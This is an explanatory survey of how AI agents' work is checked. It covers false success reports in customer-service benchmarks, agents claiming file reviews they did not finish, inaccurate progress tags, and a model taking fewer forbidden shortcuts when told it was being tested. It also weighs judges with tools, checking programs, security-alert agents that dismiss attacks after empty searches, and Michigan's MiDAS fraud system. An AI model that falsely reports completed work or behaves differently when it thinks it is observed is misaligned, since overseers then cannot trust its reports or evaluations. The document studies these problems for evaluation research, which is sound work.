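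Suppose 70 of 1,000 apparent successes are false, and such a classifier flags 100 of the 1,000. At the rates Advani measured, about 50 of the flagged cases would be false successes, and the classifier would miss the other 20. The classifier also had a higher AUROC than the best judge, 0.83 against 0.64. This is a fairer comparison than the share of false successes each caught when flagging a tenth of the cases, which Advani reports as 72% for the classifier and 13% for the judge. Those figures exaggerate the gap because the judge's test cases included a much larger share of false successes, about 45% compared with 7% for the classifier, according to calculations from the published precision and recall. When 45% of the cases are false, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of them can catch no more than 22% of the false ones. AUROC is not affected by this difference.

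The classifier has an advantage because it was trained on correct answers, so it could learn what false successes look like in this particular service. A judge starts from the general assumption that an agent that sounds finished is finished. The classifier may instead have learned Advani's search patterns, since every false success contains an announcement phrase by definition. But when Advani removed the last message, where those patterns apply, the AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, although tasks could recur in that test.

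The AppWorld classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. Agents that had repeatedly read data without changing anything tended to declare success, and agents that had tried several times to place an order tended to admit failure. However, the classifier distinguishes false declarations of success from honest admissions of failure, which an evaluator can do by reading the status. The result does not show that the classifier could tell a false declaration of success from a true one.

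A classifier also needs labels, which in this case came from comparing each run's final database with the correct one. Classifiers transferred poorly between domains, with an AUROC of about 0.69 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.83. If 12% of apparent successes are false, as in these two domains, finding 100 false ones by random checks takes about 850 look-ups. An evaluator without database access cannot do these look-ups, and a judge that queries the database itself needs the same access.

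### When the customer can see the result

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, and 79% were honest failures. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change anything. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act, and can check whether the phone works after the agent says it does.

A customer who can check may reply that the phone still doesn't work, so the agent learns of the failure before it closes the conversation. Agents may also have learned during training not to make claims the customer can disprove. Advani's counts fit either explanation.

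The results also fit explanations that have nothing to do with observation. Advani treats the telecom result as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain and its tasks differ in kind. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that transferring the customer is the correct outcome in 20 of the telecom tasks, but Advani's patterns count a transfer to a human as an honest failure. The patterns also match words such as "refunded" and "booked", which suit a shop or an airline better than a phone repair. But wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the telecom share would be 21%, less than half the airline share of 45%.

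A better test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check. τ²-bench has a mode with no customer, in which the agent declares when it is done. In one such telecom run, Wang and colleagues saw an agent declare the task done even though the connection speed was 27.5 Mbps and the task required at least 200 Mbps. So agents can falsely report success in telecom when nobody else is checking, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate to compare with 3%.

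### Reviews of files that agents never opened

An agent's own transcript can also contradict its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, and built a test, OverclaimBench, to measure it. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to take in at once, and nothing prevented the agents from reading all of it.

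A program counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls, so a single search hit was enough. An LLM judge then received the agent's report and the list of opened files, and classified what the report claimed.

Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. These 774 incomplete reviews divide as follows:

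- 409 (53%) explicitly claimed to be complete.
- 213 (28%) made no such claim but did not mention the gap.
- 152 (20%) disclosed it.

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if it stated that it was complete or didn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Readers are worse off here than in Advani's customer-service runs. Even if all 366 complete reviews were presented as complete, 63% of the reviews that disclosed no gap had one.

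The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The misses came from not reading the evidence, as agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 2% of the others. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 77%, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

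In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the main agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs. Requiring delegation made reviews more complete overall but did not improve honesty. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, but that figure is not the share of sessions with a false report.

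Overclaiming is also easier to catch than a false refund, because a supervisor needs only the full transcript to check which files the agent opened.

### Progress reports during a task

Many software frameworks use an agent's own report of its progress to decide whether it should keep working. Wang and colleagues tested such reports by requiring agents on τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or finished. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point and reading the environment state.

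Accuracy in the telecom tasks varied by stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave a correct tag at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% after finishing it.

Most of the errors understated progress. The models that did worst in the middle of a task usually chose a stage they had already passed, and only 10% to 18% of their wrong tags there marked the task as finished. After completion, every wrong tag from the three newer models was for an earlier stage. A system that waits for the agent to say it has finished may therefore wait too long.

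Some errors may come from disagreement about what "finished" means. The errors after completion were partly consistent with agents taking it to mean that the customer's problem is solved, which it isn't when an agent has correctly transferred the customer to a human.

In a separate experiment with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The task was no closer to being done, but the agent may have treated its own part as finished. Because they made both changes at once, the increase does not show the effect of either alone.

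### Error and intent

Advani's counts of false reports cannot distinguish mistakes from attempts to mislead. They are based on comparing an agent's message with a database that the agent may not have checked after it acted, so an agent that misread a tool result gets the same label as one that knew a refund had failed.

OverclaimBench comes closer, because the evidence against the claim was in the agent's own tool results. An agent can still lose track of which files it has opened, and Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that requires no inference about intent. They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete. That would be an instance of the deceptive inflation described by Lang and colleagues. Smyth and colleagues also note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported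 reducing the problem by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

Xu and colleagues also treat false completion reports as a mismatch between report and transcript, not as proof of deception. But their results show that many of the agents could have reported more accurately. When the prompt asked the agent to report limitations, false reports fell from 74% to 33% of runs for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 38% for Gemma3-12B. The instruction gave no information about whether the task had failed, so in the runs where it made the difference, the agent must have been able to notice the failure.

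Xu and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal representations to predict false reports. When the probe indicated a high risk, they prompted the agent again to check its claims against its history. Without the honesty instruction, this reduced false reports to 16% for Qwen3-8B and 19% for Gemma3-12B.

Some false reports overstate the model's confidence, which makes them different from both plain mistakes and claims the model believes are false. In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Even when such an answer is right, it would mislead a reader about how far to rely on it.

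### What developers report about newer models

Developers now test whether their own models falsely claim to have completed tasks, and they publish some results in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to make such claims, though the card's summary gives no rate. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

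An outside tester, peralice, examined the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). On a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the grader's flags were mistakes, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. peralice then found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

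The model also took fewer shortcuts when it was told it was being tested. In one task, the rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. This makes developers' own audits harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The card gives little or no estimate of how much that changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

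## How much better does a judge do when it can look at the records?

The LLM judges in Advani's tests worked from text, and confident wording misled them. A judge that can query the database doesn't have to rely on the wording. Several research groups measured the effect of this access in 2026. It improved the verdicts, but judges still looked in the wrong place or misread what they found.

Suppose an airline's AI agent calls a cancellation tool, receives the reply "request accepted", and tells the passenger that it has cancelled the reservation and refunded $686. The booking system did cancel the reservation, but the payment system later rejected the refund.

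- An LLM judge with the transcript sees the right tool call, a reply that looks like success, and a message that matches both. It will probably approve the run.
- An agentic judge that looks up the booking finds the cancellation and may stop there. It catches the error only if it also looks up the refund.
- A program written for this task looks up both every time and fails the run because there is no refund of $686. It would also fail an agent that correctly paid part of the money as a travel voucher, if the programmer had not thought of vouchers.

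### Judges with tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For everything except web research, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate what it had left behind, then let the judge inspect the result.

Tools raised the average F1 by 0.13 for both judges, from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The published error rates imply that a judge that approved every run would score about 0.67. Both judges scored below that level without tools and above it with them.

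F1 does not count correct rejections of failed runs, so the rate of false approvals is more informative here. Without tools, GPT-5-mini approved 46% of the failed runs on the database tasks, and DeepSeek approved 70%. With tools that gave them access to the database, those rates fell to 35% and 57%.

Tools helped most with office software. On presentation tasks, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76, mainly because it rejected fewer of the successful runs (29% with tools, compared with 67% without). Without tools, it probably couldn't tell much about the finished slide from a list of mouse clicks.

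A stronger model can partly make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 from the transcripts alone, which is better than GPT-5-mini with tools. This is consistent with Mahran's lemma, because a stronger model can use evidence in the transcript that a weaker one misses.

Shi and colleagues also examined the errors DeepSeek made as a judge with tools. On the database tasks, only about 9% came from skipping a look-up or using the wrong tool. In the rest, DeepSeek misread the output or reasoned badly from correct evidence. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. DeepSeek found that one copy of each was still in the original folder and recognised that this might break the instruction, but approved the run anyway.

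Allowing DeepSeek more look-ups improved its verdicts. More reasoning helped less reliably, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at the middle one. Both are 2025 models, so current models may misread less. The benefit of active checking also depends on the task. You et al. found uneven gains on benchmarks that ask which of two answers people would prefer.

### Programs that read the final state

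An agentic judge chooses what to look up each time, whereas a program makes the same look-ups for every run. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built programs that check 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications by reading saved files, settings and the applications' internal databases.

On 120 completed runs, the programs agreed with human verdicts 113 times and an LLM judge agreed 95 times. The judge could read the agent's reasoning and actions and call up screenshots, but could not read the application's state. In one spreadsheet task, the agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell instead of putting the words in two adjacent cells. These look almost the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells can easily tell them apart.

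Much of the programs' lead over the judge came from debugging. The programs agreed with the human verdicts on 85% of runs before an automated repair process and 94% after it, compared with 79% for the judge. To find bugs, Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with a language model's. The two disagreed on at least one point in 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of them. The repair process fixed 68 of those. An LLM judge can therefore help to correct a program even if the judge's verdicts are less reliable than the program's.

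One bug involved the photo application darktable. The agent had correctly tagged three photos, but the checking program looked for the tags in the wrong database file. When the query failed, the program treated the failure as proof that the tags were missing. A security analyst faces a similar risk when a search for signs of an attack finds nothing.

The researchers also left out 17 tasks that programs could not fully check, such as tasks where an arrow in a diagram had to connect the right boxes. The 113 out of 120 therefore applies to tasks that suit this kind of checking.

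### The same run with less evidence

A judge often receives less than the full transcript, because an agent may use one tool that performs several operations, delegate work to another agent, or replace the early part of a long history with a summary. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how many fewer correct verdicts judges reach as a result.

The researchers took finished runs from four benchmarks and replaced part of each transcript with a marker. They did not rerun the agents, so the work and the correct verdict stayed the same. Seven models judged the runs under four sets of instructions. The researchers then restored the missing text and asked the models to judge the runs again. They counted only cases that the judge got right with the full transcript.

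Judges lost 31.0% of those correct verdicts when composed tools hid the evidence, 30.9% when delegation hid it, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the early history. The last figure may be lower because the judge could still see the most recent events, including the final tool result. The marker also didn't summarize the missing history, whereas a real summary would give the judge some information about it, accurate or misleading.

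Restoring the text recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. The extra evidence explains only part of this recovery. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same incomplete transcript recovered 23% to 33% of the losses. Adding the names and order of the hidden actions, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact text recovered 74% to 83%. A log that lists only which tools an agent called is therefore a poor substitute for one that also includes what the tools returned.

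Hiding only about a quarter of the evidence in the selected part of the run reduced the number of correct verdicts in that test by 17% to 24%, and hiding three quarters reduced it by 21% to 31%.

Restoring a transcript can at best bring a judge back to its original accuracy, which was sometimes low. On one safety benchmark, most models scored only 55% to 62% in balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe runs) when they saw the full transcript and answered directly. Guessing would give 50%.

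### Why abstentions need a separate count

A judge that lacks evidence can abstain by reporting that it cannot reach a verdict. Sheshanarayana and Goli counted both abstentions and wrong verdicts as losses, but also reported them separately. An airline supervisor who receives an abstention knows to look up the refund, whereas a wrong approval gives the supervisor no reason to check.

The table's first two columns show what happened to correct verdicts when composed tools hid the evidence. The "no verdict" column also includes unusable answers. The last column shows how many bad runs the judge approved after correctly rejecting them when it could see the full transcript. It covers all three ways of hiding evidence on two benchmarks.

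| Judge's instructions | Became wrong | No verdict | Bad runs newly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29% |
| Request the hidden evidence if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26% |
| Abstain if insufficient, then review the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 25% |

Reviewed verdicts look best when only wrong verdicts are counted, but they look worst on total losses, where direct verdicts look best. Per 100 verdicts that were originally correct, allowing the judge to abstain prevents about 5 wrong verdicts and adds about 23 cases with no verdict. This is worthwhile if a wrong verdict is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a missing one, which is probably true for a $686 refund that takes a minute to look up. The comparison is approximate because each set of instructions started with a different set of correct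 verdicts.

Missing evidence mostly helped the agent. Judges that answered directly newly approved 41% of the bad runs but newly rejected only 7% of the good ones.

Judges that could request the hidden evidence did so in only 37% of cases. They were told to ask only when they needed it, and they often misjudged when they did. They also could not abstain. Reviewing the verdict, which gave the judge another chance to think but no new evidence, did not help much either. The review corrected 9% of the first verdicts that were wrong or missing and spoiled 29% of the correct ones.

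### Verdicts that come with evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, made abstention part of the rules for reaching a verdict. Their system checks a finished task as follows:

1. A language model lists the conditions for success. It sees the task and a description of the starting state but not the agent's work, so the agent cannot lower the standard.
2. The system records whether the transcript is enough to settle each condition or whether the evidence must come from the environment.
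3. In separate sessions, the same language model proposes a check, runs it and reviews the result.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict and keeps the evidence, so that someone else can repeat the check.

For the airline refund, one condition would be that the ledger contains a payment of $686. The system could check this only in the ledger, so the tool's reply "request accepted" would not count as evidence. If the ledger clearly contained no such payment, the verdict would be "refuted". If the system could not open the ledger, the best possible verdict would be "partial". When the transcript is the only support for the final result, the verdict is "unverified".

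Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each. The system had to pick an attempt that passed the official tests. It succeeded on 80 tasks, while an LLM judge that used the same model to score transcripts succeeded on 74. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing attempts, and on those the system succeeded on 30 and the judge on 24. An earlier transcript judge with a different model had succeeded on about 28. The scoring may also favour the new system, because the researchers counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts passed, and a system with only a few possible verdicts is more likely to produce ties.

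The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working. This raised the number of command-line tasks an agent completed from 63 to 73 out of 87, but took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent given the same computing time, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing time rather than the checks.

Looking at the environment does not help if the agent produced the evidence there. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the system wrongly approved its answer after checking it against the database the agent had repaired. In another task, the system rejected a correct program for using a standard Python module that the task had not listed. Both errors remained when the researchers switched to a stronger model.

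The system also found a mistake that the official tests had missed. One agent had written a fast program for a matrix calculation, and it passed the benchmark. After trying 4,083 inputs, the system found one for which the program broke a condition stated in the task.

### Checks written before the agent starts

People usually write a benchmark's checking programs by hand, which is too slow to do for every request a deployed service receives. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent write them instead. The agent sees the task and the starting state but no correct solution, and it finishes the program before anyone attempts the task, so what counts as passing cannot depend on how a particular attempt turned out.

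Veritas first tells the coding agent what evidence the program will receive. For customer-service tasks, this is the messages and the state of the database before and after the conversation. If comparing the two states can settle a requirement, the program must follow that comparison, even if the messages contradict it. If none of the evidence can settle a requirement, the program must mark it as unchecked. The coding agent can also consult a library of 19,603 professional rules, and it follows nine general principles, such as failing an agent that only claims success.

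In one test, a customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation, but the database had no record of the required identity check. A program written by a coding agent without these aids approved the run, but the Veritas program rejected it.

On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Veritas agreed with the official verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Seven other coding tools using the same language model ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Veritas also led on three other benchmarks, by 0.03 to 0.08. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, OpenAI's own coding tool did better than Veritas on those three.

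The researchers developed Veritas using the customer-service tasks, so its scores on two sets of command-line tasks that they added later are a fairer test. Those scores were lower, at 0.47 and 0.55. On the first set, the programs approved only 45% of the reference solutions. An airline that used programs this strict to decide which refund messages to send would hold back many true ones.

The kappa figures count a missing verdict as a wrong one, which can hide why a tool did badly. On the first set of command-line tasks, a tool called pi had the best agreement, 0.67, on the cases it judged, but its overall score was 0.05 because it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 cases. Most of the test cases were artificial, such as a run without its last database change, and real attempts may be harder to judge.

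### Access outside a benchmark

The researchers who tested judges and programs against an environment could give them access that many evaluators lack. Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state. Wei and colleagues ran their programs on the machine where the agent had worked, and Zhang and colleagues supplied copies of the database.

An airline could do much of this with its own booking system. But it cannot recreate a card processor's ledger, and replaying a real refund would pay the customer twice. A British benefits office cannot query claimants' bank accounts either.

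Evaluators in this position can still decide in advance which record would settle the question and abstain if they cannot see it. This avoids a false approval, but the passenger still doesn't know whether the refund is coming. She would need whoever holds the ledger to tell her, perhaps in a signed confirmation.

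## What should an evaluator conclude when a search of the records finds nothing?

An evaluator who can open the records may still find nothing in them. For example, a security analyst searches the logs for other activity from a suspicious address and gets no results, or a benefits office looks for a claimant's reply and finds none. The record may not exist, or the search may have missed it.

### How much an empty search should lower the risk

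Suppose 18% of a company's security alerts come from attacks and the rest from harmless activity. For each alert, an analyst searches the logs for further traces of an attacker. When the alert is harmless, the search returns nothing 95% of the time. The analyst also needs to know the search's coverage, c, which is the share of attacks for which it would find a trace. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an attack after an empty search:

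P(attack | nothing found) = 0.18(1 − c) / (0.18(1 − c) + 0.82 × 0.95)

The numerator is the share of alerts that are attacks the search misses. The denominator is the share of all alerts for which the search returns nothing.

For every 1,000 alerts, a search with 60% coverage returns nothing for 72 attacks and 779 harmless alerts. The risk of an attack after an empty result is therefore 72 in 851, or about 8.5%. With 10% coverage, the search misses 162 attacks and the risk is still about 17%, hardly lower than before the search. At 5% coverage, an empty result doesn't change the risk, because attacks and harmless alerts are equally likely to produce one.

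The analyst has to know what share of attacks the search would find before treating an empty result as evidence. The analyst could estimate this by staging some attacks and running the search on them. Past attacks are a less reliable test, since the company only knows about the ones it found.

A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each cover 60% of attacks reduce the risk to 3.7%, while running the same search twice leaves it at 8.5%.

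Even an 8.5% risk of an attack may be too high to close an alert. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as passing a harmless alert to a colleague, the analyst should close the alert only when the risk is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A single search would need to cover about 91% of attacks to bring the risk that low.

### What AI agents did after empty searches

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tests how language models handle this problem. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded computer and network logs, including a multi-stage attack, through ordinary monitoring software. An agent receives one of the resulting alerts, searches the logs for whatever else it needs, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack (the 18% in the example above).

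The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in a single pass.
- ReAct chooses each search in light of the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision.

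Direct-Prompt did best despite using the least computation, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attacks (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification, which used the most computation, dismissed 70.2%.

Agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when they had found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, finding nothing changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points with any of the five methods.

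Across all the methods, agents dismissed an alert without having retrieved any records 1,148 times. In 211 of those cases (18.4%), the alert came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of all alerts. Retrieving no records therefore gave almost no information about whether an alert came from the attack, yet the agents acted as if it were reassuring.

Empty searches explain only some of the 602 missed attacks, because the agent had retrieved something in 391 of them. The association also doesn't prove that finding nothing caused the dismissals, since attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise for other reasons. But at least one method escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, so the same model could find enough evidence to escalate most of them.

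Agents also did no extra work before dismissing an alert, even though nobody was likely to check that decision. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Only Direct-Prompt retrieved about as much in both cases.

Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly withdrew escalations, and detected attacks fell from 121 to 67. The agent retrieved no new records before 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals.

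### An investigator, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to correct these habits. It divides the work between three language-model roles and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for, up to five times per round. The program runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed to run.
2. The Strategist commits to a proposed decision and cites the evidence for it.
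3. The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal, or that some specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round, up to a maximum of three.

An empty search does not by itself justify dismissing an alert. The Judge also needs evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate.

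In one case, the monitoring software reported a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins by the same user within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. Here the absence of failed logins was useful evidence because the search had covered the account's history for the surrounding period.

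AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 18.0% for a perfect system. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The challenge and the separate judge, the most distinctive parts of the design, do not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time clearing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50. The extra roles reduced the number of false alarms from about five to one. When GPT-4.1 played all the roles, the Judge never ordered a second round, so we can learn little from the main test about whether asking for missing evidence works.

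The drop more likely came from how the Strategist worked, including its instructions. Tsegai and colleagues told it that the alert's own text is often the only sign of scanning and similar activity, and that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless. They gave the five comparison methods the same model and search tools, but do not report giving them this advice. If telling an agent what an empty search means is enough to prevent most of the misses, that is a simpler remedy than using three roles. Testing Direct-Prompt with the same advice would show whether it is enough.

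### A two-line rule that beats the system

Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches one of its detection rules. Tsegai and colleagues publish a table of how many attacks and harmless alerts came from each rule, and the attacks mostly came from different rules than the harmless alerts. One rule, which detects a web-server error, accounts for 187 attacks, and another, which detects repeated errors from the same source, accounts for 33. Neither produced any harmless alerts. An evaluator who escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would catch 220 of the 225 attacks without searching any records.

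| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | about 1 | 0.74 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Escalate the two web-server rules | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |

The comparison is unfair to AIDA, since writing this rule requires knowing the answers. But it means that an agent can score very well on this benchmark without a good investigation, by learning that web-server errors are suspicious and mail logins are not. The researchers used 170 other alerts from the same four days to adjust AIDA's instructions. If those had a similar mix, about 30 were attacks, nearly all from the two web-server rules.

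In a working company, faulty software also causes web-server errors, so the same rule would flag both attacks and harmless activity. An investigator would have to use the surrounding records to tell them apart, which is the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. AIDA's results offer little evidence of that skill. It caught 217 of the 220 attacks that involved scanning a website for hidden directories or WordPress weaknesses, but only one of the other five, which are too few to estimate a rate.

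A second recording gives somewhat better evidence. It covers five days and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and the researchers made no further adjustments to the instructions. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. But this recording comes from the same family of datasets, and without a breakdown by detection rule, readers can't tell whether a simple rule would have done equally well.

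It missed only one attack there, again because its search covered too little. The attacker had requested a long series of web addresses, each once. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert, so it found only that alert. A search for other requests from the same source could have revealed the series. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the Strategist.

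The design's performance also depends heavily on the model. On the 54-attack test, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.95, but the much larger GPT-OSS 120B reached only 0.72, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.10.

### When the evaluator knows where to look

Agents do well when given the right evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents 135 network alerts, each with a file of captured traffic. GPT-5 correctly distinguished attacks from false alarms in 98 of 100 cases from one dataset and 34 of 35 from another. Because the file contained the relevant traffic, an agent that read it carefully and found no sign of an attack had good reason to dismiss the alert.

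The models and attacks also differed, so the gap between these scores and those on ALERT-BENCH doesn't measure how much harder it is to find the evidence. In the smaller dataset, an agent that called every alert false would have been right 30 times out of 35. In a separate set of 25 longer investigations, which required agents to reconstruct what an attacker had done, the best model answered every question correctly in only eight.

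Alerts from real companies are harder to score, partly because some investigations end without a clear answer. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, used several thousand investigations from company security teams. Their system of specialised agents scored an F1 of 0.78 at identifying alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. They label cases with insufficient evidence "undetermined", but their main score groups these with alerts found to be harmless, as needing no action.

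Outside a benchmark, an evaluator may never learn whether a dismissed alert was a real attack. Tsegai and colleagues could report that 99.3% of AIDA's dismissals were correct because their benchmark included the answers. A company usually does not look at an alert again after closing it, so its statistics can't distinguish a dismissed attack from a correct dismissal. This is known as the problem of selective labels.

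### Michigan counted missing records as fraud

An empty search can also lead an evaluator to accuse someone. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS used fixed rules, not a language model, but it had to judge claims from incomplete records, as an AI agent would.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how MiDAS handled claims that did not match an employer's wage report. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it concluded that the claimant had deliberately lied. It drew the same conclusion from certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied intending to mislead anyone. The agency then demanded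 the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. It billed one woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are less likely to answer than honest ones. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before the questionnaire arrived, and had moved house or no longer checked their online accounts. If 80% of honest claimants and 80% of dishonest ones fail to answer for such reasons, a missing reply does not change the probability of fraud.

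Some claimants had replied, but MiDAS missed their replies. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, describes how Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency. The fax went into a separate store for scanned documents, which MiDAS could not read, and the system found him guilty of fraud. A judge reversed the finding. Records from the agency's old computer also caused trouble. Two months before MiDAS started, Robert Kester truthfully reported that he had quit his job, and the agency refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still accused him of fraud. Judges' decisions and consultants' reports suggest that some older records were lost or damaged when the agency converted them, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

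When the state reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings, it decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A wider review followed, of cases that the claimants had never appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

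| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

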